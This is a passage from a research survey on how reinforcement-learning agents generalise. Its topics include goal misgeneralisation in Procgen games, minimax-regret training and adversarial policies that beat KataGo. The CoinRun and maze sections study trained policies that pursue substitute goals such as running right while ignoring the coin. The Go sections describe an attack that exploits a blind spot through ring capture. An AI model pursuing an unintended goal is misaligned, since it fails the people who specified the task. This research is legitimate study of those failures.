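Many Procgen buttons do the same thing, so a trained policy can choose randomly among them, and researchers might mistake this randomness for a sign that it has not finished learning. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of action i. With 15 actions, its maximum is ln 15 ≈ 2.71, when all are equally likely. In Miner, three buttons move the character left, so a policy that always goes left and presses the three equally often has an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, although its behaviour is predictable.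 In the eight games, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from choices among buttons with the same effect. Miner's policies had 77% of the maximum entropy and still played far better than chance.

Keshari also examined the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested policies on unseen levels, and all eleven sampled their policies' actions, nine of them without explicitly setting this in the code that runs the test. They treated training and test levels alike, so this doesn't make their results wrong. Procgen also picks different test levels each time unless the experimenter fixes the seed, which is a less visible problem. In one comparison of two networks on Heist, the p-value for the difference in test scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on which levels it picked.

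Keshari's study has one author, uses one training algorithm and covers half of the Procgen games, mostly with short training runs that left the policies weak. The Heist result is harder to dismiss, because it held after longer training and because Keshari reads a similarly low final score off the curve that Cobbe and colleagues published for that game. Random play is also a very low bar. The Procgen researchers used a stricter one, a policy trained with the screen blanked out, when they put all their games on a common scale of

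(score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

In CoinRun, random play scores 3.28 out of 10, and the blind policy, which can't see the screen, scores 5. A trained policy that scores 5.72 is clearly better than random play, but seeing the screen has improved its score very little.

### Learning from recorded play

A policy trained on recordings cannot try out actions during training, so it can learn only from what the recordings cover. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded fully trained policies playing 200 levels of each Procgen game, then trained new policies on the recordings and tested them on 100 unseen levels. They compared behaviour cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards to estimate how good each action is, and with sequence models, which predict the next action from a stretch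 of earlier play.

Behaviour cloning did best on both training and unseen levels, but every method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays the game itself. The sequence models came close to behaviour cloning on the training levels but fell well behind it on new ones. Offline reinforcement learning did not beat behaviour cloning even when half the recordings came from a policy only half as good as the expert, although it can tell good moves from bad and so might be expected to do better with mediocre play. To check their code, Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested on a single level, where offline reinforcement learning matched or beat behaviour cloning on mediocre recordings in most games, as earlier work had found. The advantage disappeared only when agents were trained on many levels and tested on new ones. Increasing the variety of the recorded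 play helped all the methods on unseen levels, but increasing only the amount did not.

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) suggests why coverage matters so much. In one experiment, an agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid. During training it always starts in the same corner and has to reach a neighbouring corner. In the test it starts in a different corner. The agent stores a separate value for each action in each square, so it has no images to interpret and no representation to learn. An agent that mostly took the best action it knew learned the training route perfectly but often did badly from the new corner. An agent that favoured actions it had rarely tried also learned the training route, and it reliably found the best route from the new corner.

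An expert's recordings resemble the first agent's experience, because an expert seldom ends up in the awkward positions where a weaker player needs help. Jiang and colleagues draw the same comparison with imitation learning. This gap in experience would fit the results on recorded play, though Mediratta and colleagues did not test it as the cause. It also means that a good encoder may not be enough, because recognising a part of the environment does not teach a policy what to do there.

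In offline reinforcement learning, nothing in the data would correct an estimate that is too high for an action missing from the recordings, so most methods deliberately estimate low, which researchers call pessimism. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more for generalisation than its amount, which some had blamed for poor results. They study environments where some situations are rotated copies of others and have the same best action. For infinitely wide networks, they prove that behaviour in new situations can be optimal with any amount of pessimism, as long as the estimates are the same for all rotated copies in training and the best action's estimate stays far enough above the others. Even mild pessimism can lead to arbitrarily bad results if it differs between copies.

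The researchers tested this on a simulated two-joint arm whose hand has to reach the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle during training and anywhere on the circle in the test. They first trained networks directly on pessimistic values they had designed. Symmetric pessimism as large as the maximum return gave a training return of 1.0 and a test return of 0.99. Asymmetric pessimism of the same size also gave 1.0 in training, but only 0.68 in the test.

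The next experiment used training recordings from a single shoulder position. With expert recordings, one offline method scored 0.49. Adding rotated copies of the observations to the training data raised this to 0.94, and penalising the network for giving different outputs for an observation and its rotated copy raised it to 0.98. With poor recordings, the three scores were 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85, so the penalty helped more when the data were worse.

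These are large improvements, but Weltevrede and colleagues knew the relevant symmetry beforehand and built it into the training. They tested the method on one simple task, and they note that it may be limited to cases where the symmetry is known. In Procgen, nobody can list the transformations that turn one level of a game into all the others, so a network would have to learn from data which differences between levels are irrelevant.

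### New levels and new tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested whether learning to predict the environment helps an agent play unseen levels. They used MuZero, an agent that learns a world model and uses it to search through possible moves before acting. MuZero's model is trained to predict only rewards, the value of a situation and good actions, so it can leave out details that seem irrelevant to the score. The researchers added self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the data themselves. One version was trained to reconstruct the image, another to identify which later frame could follow from the current one, and the third to predict its own future internal representation.

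Each agent trained on 500 hard levels per Procgen game. On the common scale described above, MuZero averaged 0.50 on unseen levels, against 0.36 for a similar agent without a world model. Adding self-supervision raised MuZero's score to 0.57 with reconstruction, 0.63 with frame matching and 0.64 with representation prediction. Self-supervision hardly helped with only 10 training levels but helped substantially with 100 or more. Anand and colleagues also found that, among agents with equal training scores, the self-supervised ones generally did better on new levels, so faster learning doesn't explain the whole improvement.

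In Chaser, a maze game with enemies, the plain MuZero representation captured the character's exact position only at the current step. With reconstruction, the model could predict the position several steps ahead. This evidence comes from a visual comparison of the networks on two games, but it suggests that rewards alone may be too weak a signal for learning where things are.

Unlike a new level, which keeps the rules and goal but changes the layout or appearance, a new task keeps the world but changes what earns a reward. For example, a robot that learned to pick up a cube might have to push it instead. Anand and colleagues tested agents on new tasks in Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, after training them on either 10 or 45 of the tasks. For this comparison, they used image reconstruction as the self-supervised signal.

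| Agent | Procgen, unseen levels | New tasks after 10 training tasks | New tasks after 45 training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% |

Planning with a world model still helped, but self-supervision made almost no difference. Success rates on the new tasks were all low, even though MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of trials on the 10 training tasks. Further training on the new tasks worked better when it started from these networks than from scratch, which is evidence of some transfer. Reconstruction again brought no clear benefit during that training, although the final success rates were a few points higher with it.

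The networks may still have had concepts that were useful for the new tasks. As Anand and colleagues note, an agent that understands how the arm moves still has to discover what the new task rewards, and this search may be the bottleneck. They also suspect that the training tasks biased both the data and the representation towards what those tasks needed, and they suggest a more exploratory first phase. Their self-supervision ran alongside training on rewards, so it was not pretraining in the sense of the claim under test. The Procgen result supports the idea that predicting observations improves a representation, but an agent trained first without rewards might learn something different.

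### Changes the generator never makes

A policy can also overfit to the level generator. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained policies on generated levels of four arcade games and tested them on five human-designed levels per game. One game was Frogs, a version of Frogger in which the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top. A policy trained on Frogs levels of gradually increasing difficulty won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty setting but none of the human-designed levels, which the researchers judged to be comparably difficult.

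The researchers estimated that each generator could produce between about 10⁸ and 10²⁴ levels, depending on the difficulty. But a generator's levels all followed one pattern, which the human-designed levels did not share. Solarfox, in which the player collects gems while dodging bullets, was an exception. A policy trained on its generated levels scored 63% of the maximum on new hard generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones, though this result comes from a single training run. Justesen and colleagues concluded that transfer to human-designed levels depends heavily on how the generator works.

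The standard test on unseen levels cannot detect this kind of overfitting, because the training and test levels come from the same generator. CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the far right, so a policy that looks for the coin and a policy that only runs right while avoiding obstacles get the same score on every level it can produce. A gap of zero between training and test scores after two million levels therefore doesn't show which policy the network learned. Researchers later had to move the coin to find out.

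## Tests built to make a trained policy fail

A test can break a correlation that held throughout training, such as the coin's fixed position in CoinRun, and so present situations the level generator doesn't produce. An experimenter with no particular correlation in mind can instead search for situations where the policy does badly, often by training a second program to find them. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists and show how much effort it took to find, but not how often the weakness would matter in ordinary use.

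### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained policies on CoinRun levels where the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. It then tested them with the coin in random places that the character could reach. The policies still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

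This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. A policy that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but only because it had lost its competence. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted the two failures separately. In a capability failure, the character dies or gets stuck without reaching the coin or the end. In goal misgeneralisation, it reaches the end without the coin. A character that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so they also calculated how often the character would miss an invisible coin. The trained policies missed the visible coin less often than that, so they did not ignore it entirely.

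Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of the usual 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

The researchers built three more environments, also by modifying Procgen games.

| Environment | Training | Test | Typical behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere reachable | Runs to the end |
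| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | A yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Goes to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, running right worked in every training level, but a policy can also keep a substitute goal that works less reliably. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within a region around the corner, the policy kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In the game with keys, only opening a chest earned a reward. The policy may have learned to pursue keys because it found them more often than it opened chests, and because more keys nearly always meant more opened chests in training.

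The coloured objects are a different case because the training data don't determine which object is correct. Going to the gem is a mistake only if the designer meant "line" rather than "yellow thing", and the training reward was the same under either meaning.

A single training run can produce two different substitutes for the intended goal. The training algorithm trains a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward, and the two share most of a network. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy ran straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall".

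Saying what a policy is pursuing requires some standard for when it is pursuing anything. The paper's formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d).

The first explanation, that the policy pursues a goal, averages over possible goals R, weighted by their prior probabilities η. The second averages over fixed rules d that react to observations without any goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and the first explanation is more probable on average. The researchers tried this on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The probability of a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation is intractable in large environments,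 so for the video games the researchers proposed a plausible goal and checked it against the behaviour.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Randomising the coin's position requires somebody to notice that it never varies. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a method that does not require knowing the substitute goal in advance.

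A level is distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the substitute goal and still fall more than C short of the best return for the true goal. In all other levels, pursuing the substitute optimally is also optimal for the true goal. Returns are scaled from 0 to 1, and α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and after deployment. Ordinary training tries to maximise average return and in practice gets within some distance ε of the maximum. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy comes within ε of the maximum in training but pursues the substitute perfectly after deployment, where its average return for the true goal is more than βC below the best.

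For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average during training. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse loses more than C. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

The alternative is to minimise the worst expected regret, where regret is again the shortfall from the best achievable return:

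choose π to minimise max_Λ G(π; Λ).

Here Λ is a mixture of levels chosen by an adversary and G is the policy's expected regret on it. The second theorem is that any policy within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best return on every mixture of the available levels. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture. If the policy sees only part of the level, the bound grows by the regret that no single policy could avoid.

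Regret is a better target for the adversary than low return. Every policy has a low return in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary trained to minimize return could keep choosing such mazes and teach the mouse nothing. Regret in those mazes is zero because no policy could do better.

The guarantee assumes that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how close existing algorithms come to meeting it in three maze games on small grids. In one game the cheese is usually in a corner, in another it is usually on a dish, and the third is a version of the game with keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested the policies only on distinguishing levels.

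Ordinary training used a fixed mixture of levels. The regret-based methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. One method could add only levels sampled from the original mixture, while a more flexible one also made small random edits to stored levels. To estimate regret, both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return on a level, and the practical choice is the policy's highest score on that level so far. For comparison, the researchers also used an algorithm that solves each maze to get the exact value.

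| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | Needed about 10% distinguishing levels with the corner and the keys, and about 1% with the dish |
| Regret-based methods | All coped with 1% in the corner game |
| Level editing with the exact best return | Coped in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001% |
| Level editing with the practical estimate | Did worse than the fixed mixture in the game with keys and chests |

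A plausible cause of the last result is that a policy rarely gets a high score by chance where chests are scarce, so the highest score on record is far below what is possible. The estimated regret is then too low, and the adversary favours the wrong levels. An exact solver would fix this, but few real tasks have one. When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the editing method worked only if its edits could create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that current methods do not always find the policy their theorem calls for.

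### Feedback from a language model

Pretraining might supply information that the training levels leave out. A language model's pretraining text includes a great deal about mice and cheese, so the model might identify the cheese as the mouse's goal wherever it is in the maze. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this with GPT-4 Turbo and the maze in which the cheese is always in or near the upper right corner.

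The researchers trained an agent on the game's own reward for two thirds of a 75-million-step run. They then paused training, gave GPT-4 a description of the maze and 300 recorded episodes, and asked how the training might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer included the problem that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. At GPT-4's suggestion, they put the cheese anywhere in the maze and recorded 158 episodes of the agent's behaviour. They formed 1,800 pairs from these episodes and asked GPT-4 which episode in each pair was better, presenting each pair in both orders because GPT-4 tended to favour whichever came second. They then trained a reward model, a network that predicts these preferences, and used it in place of the game's reward for the rest of the run, with the agent back in the original mazes.

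The new reward improved scores over the ordinary reward on mazes with randomly placed cheese for seven of ten sizes of the training region, and matched it for the other three. The agent kept a perfect training score throughout. The gain was largest at size 4 and disappeared when the agent trained with the cheese always in the same corner, even though the reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In the agent's training mazes, running to the corner and running to the cheese were the same behaviour, so no reward could favour one over the other.

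GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer. But it correctly judged whether a recorded path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases. Half of the paths were successes, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise a task it cannot do itself.

The experiment is weak evidence that pretrained concepts resolve ambiguity. It covers one game and one language model. GPT-4 judged mazes in which the cheese was placed as freely as in the final test, so information about the test conditions reached the agent through the reward model. The researchers did not compare their method with training the agent directly on those mazes, because they were interested in cases where that is impossible. Most importantly, their prompts stated that the goal was to reach the cheese, so the intention came from people,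 while GPT-4 contributed knowledge of how training can go wrong and some ability to judge paths.

In the maze with coloured objects, pretrained concepts of "yellow" and "line" would still not determine which one the designer wants, as in Armstrong's concept extrapolation. An instruction could specify this if the policy follows it, but some robot policies ignore their instructions.

### Searching for weaknesses in Go programs

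In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Unlike the experimenters in the tests so far, they did not know in advance which correlation to break. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and during a game it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

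The researchers trained an adversary by having it play thousands of games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it could not see the weights. Its only advantage was training against one particular opponent.

The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to end the game by passing while it was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

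This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. But the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

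*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to add hand-written positions from the cyclic attack to its training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. For the third, they trained a new program with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so they thought it might misjudge large rings. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

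| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Offers a trade that leaves KataGo unable to recapture | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
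| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped new adversaries, though some made attacks harder. Defending against a fixed attack was easy, and KataGo's hand-written positions made it immune to the original adversary. More search also helped. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same blind spots.

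Later work got more encouraging results from changing the network design. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On positions from 24 games recorded by Wang and colleagues, the attack's estimated chance of success was 24% against the mixed network, down from 70% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. This was an easier test, because the attacks were fixed, and Tseng and colleagues had found fixed attacks easy to defend against.

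*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations where a policy does badly, without training an adversary to find them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks that generate sequences of moves in a board game, using adversaries that play only legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. One adversary picks the move that makes an illegal reply most likely. Another picks the move that most increases the error of a probe that reads the board position from the network's internal activity. If raising the probe's error also produces illegal moves, this is some evidence that the network uses the board position that the probe reads.

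### Worst cases and ordinary use

KataGo's users could reasonably doubt that this weakness matters to them. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. Go is too complex for perfect play, so KataGo had to have some weakness, and an adversary with enough computing time would probably find one. For someone choosing a program to practise against, KataGo's average strength is more useful to know than its results against such an adversary.

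Average performance stops being a useful measure once somebody has a reason to bring about the rare case, because a position that comes up once in a million ordinary games can come up in every game against an opponent who knows how to reach it. The attack also worked without access to the program being attacked. The adversary trained on KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people have since used the ring strategy to beat several more.

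The objection is weaker against the tests with the coin and the cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random rather than searching for the worst position, and the policies failed on average. A designer might easily encounter this kind of distribution shift, and the training score did not indicate that the policies would fail under it.

Tseng and colleagues set a modest standard for Go programs, that they should not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid. Amateurs easily learn to see when a ring of stones is in danger, and the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside makes little difference to them. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they had trained on but lost when the rings were slightly different. This behaviour suggests that the programs lack a stable concept of a surrounded group, though they could have the concept but fail to use it in some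 positions.

Neither the Go programs nor the game-playing policies were first trained without rewards, so their failures are not direct evidence against pretraining. KataGo still gives a reason not to expect too much from prediction alone. Besides choosing moves and estimating who will win, its network learned to predict the opponent's next move and which player would own each point of the board. The ownership prediction should depend on whether a group will survive, yet KataGo still misjudged the rings.

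## Skills and world models learned without task rewards

Unlike the game-playing policies and Go programs, some agents train before they receive a task reward. They might learn a set of skills, or a world model in which they can later train for whatever task they are given. Both approaches need a substitute for the task reward, and the choice of substitute affects what transfers to new situations.

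### How an agent discovers skills

A skill policy π(a|s, z) chooses an action from the state s and a skill vector z. The training program draws z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed throughout. At first, a simulated robot twitches in much the same way whatever the value of z, so the substitute reward has to make the behaviour depend on z.

METRA, a method from 2024 that *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* takes as its starting point, does this with a second network, φ. It maps each state to a point in a space with few dimensions (two for the walking robots). For a step from state s to state s′, the policy earns

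(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Training adjusts the policy and φ to maximize this reward, under the constraint that φ maps states one step apart to points at most 1 apart.

Suppose z = (1, 0) and a step moves the robot by (0.8, 0.6) in φ. The move has length 1, the longest allowed, and its reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. The reward for the same move would be 0.6 if z were (0, 1), and the maximum of 1 if z were (0.8, 0.6).

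Over a whole episode the intermediate points cancel, so the total is (φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z. The constraint keeps states that are n steps apart at most n apart in φ, so training cannot raise this total just by stretching φ's space. The policy has to reach states that take many steps to get to, in the direction that z specifies. A walking robot therefore learns to walk far, in different directions for different z. Location takes the robot longest to change, so φ comes to represent it without being programmed to.

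DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is an older method that rewards skills for being distinguishable. A network called the discriminator looks at the state and guesses which skill is running. The reward is

ln q(z|s) − ln p(z),

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With 50 equally likely skills, a discriminator that gives the true one a probability of ½ yields a reward of ln 0.5 − ln 0.02 ≈ 3.2. Certainty yields 3.9, and the reward cannot go higher. Fifty slightly different postures could reach that ceiling, so a DIAYN agent has little reason to go anywhere. Methods of this kind often find redundant skills, or skills confined to a small area, when the state has many dimensions.

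### Skills tied to the place where they were learned

METRA's policy receives the full state, including the robot's coordinates. In one test, the robot always started at (0, 0) during training. When the researchers then ran the same skills from other starting points, the robot followed different paths. One plausible reason is that a skill such as "walk east" ran only at the origin and to the east of it during training, so the policy was never trained on that skill in the west.

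The researchers' remedy, GenDa, changes METRA in two ways. METRA reuses recorded episodes, but φ keeps changing, so the z stored with an episode may no longer describe its path. The first change replaces this z with the direction the episode moves under the current φ. An extra term in the training objective keeps these directions spread out, because φ could otherwise map every episode to the same direction.

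The second change is an information bottleneck, which limits what the policy can know. An encoder turns the state s into a representation ℓ, which the policy receives in place of s. The encoder trains to maximise

I(ℓ; s) − I(ℓ; φ(s)),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In practice, a decoder has to reconstruct the state from ℓ and φ(s) together. Since φ(s) already supplies the location, ℓ only has to supply the rest, such as the positions of the joints. When the researchers trained separate decoders on each code for an image-based robot, φ had mostly kept the background colour and lost the robot's posture, while ℓ had kept the posture and lost the colour.

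This design assumes that the policy does not need the information φ captures. That is reasonable on a flat floor, but a robot that had to step over a ditch at a fixed place might need its own position.

To test the skills, the researchers froze the skill policy and trained a controller on top of it. The controller takes the full state and the goal as input, picks a new z every 25 steps, and gets 1 point for reaching the goal. In the easier task, the robot starts at the origin, as in pretraining. In the harder task, the start and goal are random and at least 3 units apart. The table shows success rates.

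| Robot and input | METRA, fixed start | METRA, random start | GenDa, fixed start | GenDa, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, numerical state | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped, numerical state | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Humanoid, images | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Quadruped, images | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With numerical states, METRA loses more than 90% of its success on both robots, while GenDa loses 18% on the humanoid and 55% on the quadruped. The gap is much smaller with images, where METRA loses about half its success and GenDa loses a little over a third. Exact coordinates may be easier to overfit to than a view of the floor, though the experiment did not isolate this effect.

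Random starts also make the task harder, because the controller has to learn routes between many pairs of points with no more training than before. Distribution shift therefore does not explain the whole drop. A version of GenDa without the bottleneck partly controls for this, because it faced the same task as the full version. On the quadruped, it covered a lot of ground during pretraining but did poorly from random starts. The bottleneck therefore accounts for the difference between the two versions, but nobody knows how much of METRA's fall from 0.81 to 0.04 comes from the harder task. The results also rest on four training runs per method, and the researchers who ran the comparison designed one of the methods.

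They also changed the background for the image-based quadruped and measured state coverage, the number of floor squares the robot visited in 48 episodes with randomly drawn skills.

| Background | With bottleneck | Without bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 331 | 335 |
| Four plain colours | 268 (81%) | 137 (41%) |
| Colour gradients | 206 (62%) | 78 (23%) |

Without the bottleneck, the robot loses over three quarters of its coverage on gradient backgrounds. With the bottleneck, it still loses 38% after a purely cosmetic change. The researchers used no image augmentation, which might have reduced both losses. They warn that METRA's preference for large movements hinders the fine control needed for handling objects, so success at walking may be weak evidence of how the cube robot will perform.

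### World models learned by curiosity

An agent can also use practice without task rewards to learn a world model, and choose its behaviour later. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which explores wherever its model's predictions are uncertain. Alongside the world model, five small networks each predict the features of the next image, and the agent's reward is the variance of their predictions. If the five predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some feature, the variance is 2.5. Once the agent has collected enough data there, they all predict about 3 and the reward falls to nearly zero.

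An agent rewarded for prediction error, the simplest form of curiosity, might watch coin tosses forever because it can never predict them. Rewarding disagreement avoids this problem, since the five networks would all learn to predict the average outcome and stop disagreeing. Plan2Explore also trains its exploration policy inside the world model, so the agent can seek out situations it expects to be unfamiliar. A version that could look only one step beyond its recorded experience did worse.

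When the researchers have a task for the agent, they supply a reward function, use it to label the recorded experience, and train a task policy entirely on imagined sequences from the world model. They call this zero-shot because the agent has no further contact with the environment, but it still involves a great deal of training, unlike the zero-shot tests on unseen game levels. Other methods prepare policies for any reward in advance. Across 20 simulated control tasks with only images as input, Plan2Explore nearly matched Dreamer, an agent that had received the task reward throughout, and did better on one hopping task.

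Sekar and colleagues also trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used its world model to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These policies did no better than policies from a model trained on random movements. Plan2Explore's model, learned without task rewards, supported all four tasks. Each experiment used only three training runs, but the result suggests that a task reward can narrow an agent's experience so much that even the reverse of the task is unfamiliar. The cheetah's body and surroundings stayed the same, so this is evidence of transfer to new goals, not to new conditions.

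Curiosity has many variants, and earlier comparisons tested only a few at a time. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 substitute rewards in one agent built on DreamerV3, a successor to Dreamer. They sorted the rewards into three families: curiosity, which favours experiences for which the model's predictions are poor or uncertain; entropy, which favours states the agent has rarely visited; and competency, which favours behaviours with distinguishable outcomes and includes DIAYN. Each reward could affect the world model only through the data it led the agent to collect.

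The researchers tested the models before any practice on the task (zero-shot) and, in two environments, after limited practice (few-shot). For the few-shot tests, they kept the world model and the recorded data but trained a new task policy.

| Environment | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 25 control tasks, body readings | Many methods matched agents trained with the task reward | Not tested across the suite |
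| Two-legged walker (stand, walk, run) | Best methods equalled or came close to task-trained agents | Best methods beat training from scratch after 200,000 steps of running |
| Craftax, images | Best method reached 51% of the task-trained score | 15.8 for the best method, 5.9 from scratch, after 500,000 steps |
| Robot kitchen | One method always opened the microwave; none opened the hinged cabinet | Not tested |

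Craftax is a fast version of Crafter, a survival game in which some achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, depend on several earlier ones. Many of the entropy and competency methods that beat random exploration on the control tasks gave no benefit on Craftax. Competency methods also transferred badly on the walker when the input was images. Keller and colleagues suspect that these methods have trouble estimating mutual information from images, and that Craftax requires more memory than the world model has.

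The best few-shot result in Craftax came from Never Give Up, a method that multiplies two measures of novelty, one relative to recent states in the same episode and one relative to everything the agent has seen. An agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to match the pretrained agent's score of 15.8, more than six times as many as the pretrained agent took on the task itself. Counting its 5 million steps of pretraining, however, the pretrained agent used 5.5 million. If pretraining saved as many steps on further tasks in the same world, the pretrained agent would need fewer steps in total by the second task. Keller and colleagues call these efficiency figures descriptive, partly because they scored the pretrained agent with greedy actions and the agent trained from scratch with sampled ones. The choice between greedy and sampled actions made a large difference in Keshari's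 Procgen tests.

The strongest family of methods in the comparison combined curiosity with reconstructing the observations, and simple forms often performed as well as elaborate ones. These results do not show robustness to distribution shift, because the agents received new rewards in the same world they had explored.

### Practising in many environments

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, studied which environments an agent should explore most when it explores without a task reward. Their simulated robots cross terrain of different steepness or push blocks around arenas that differ in size and in the number and colour of blocks.

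They start from minimax regret, the criterion that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for goal misgeneralisation, but take the worst case over all reward functions as well as all environments. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that γ is the discount on each later step, and that the world model encodes the agent's history without losing anything relevant. If a policy is optimal according to the model, its regret in the real environment is at most

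4γ/(1 − γ)² × (expected model error).

Here the error is the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states, averaged over a policy that seeks out the model's mistakes. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies this error by 39,600, while no policy can get a total reward above 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the average error is below about 0.25%. It gives a reason to reduce the largest errors but no practical guarantee.

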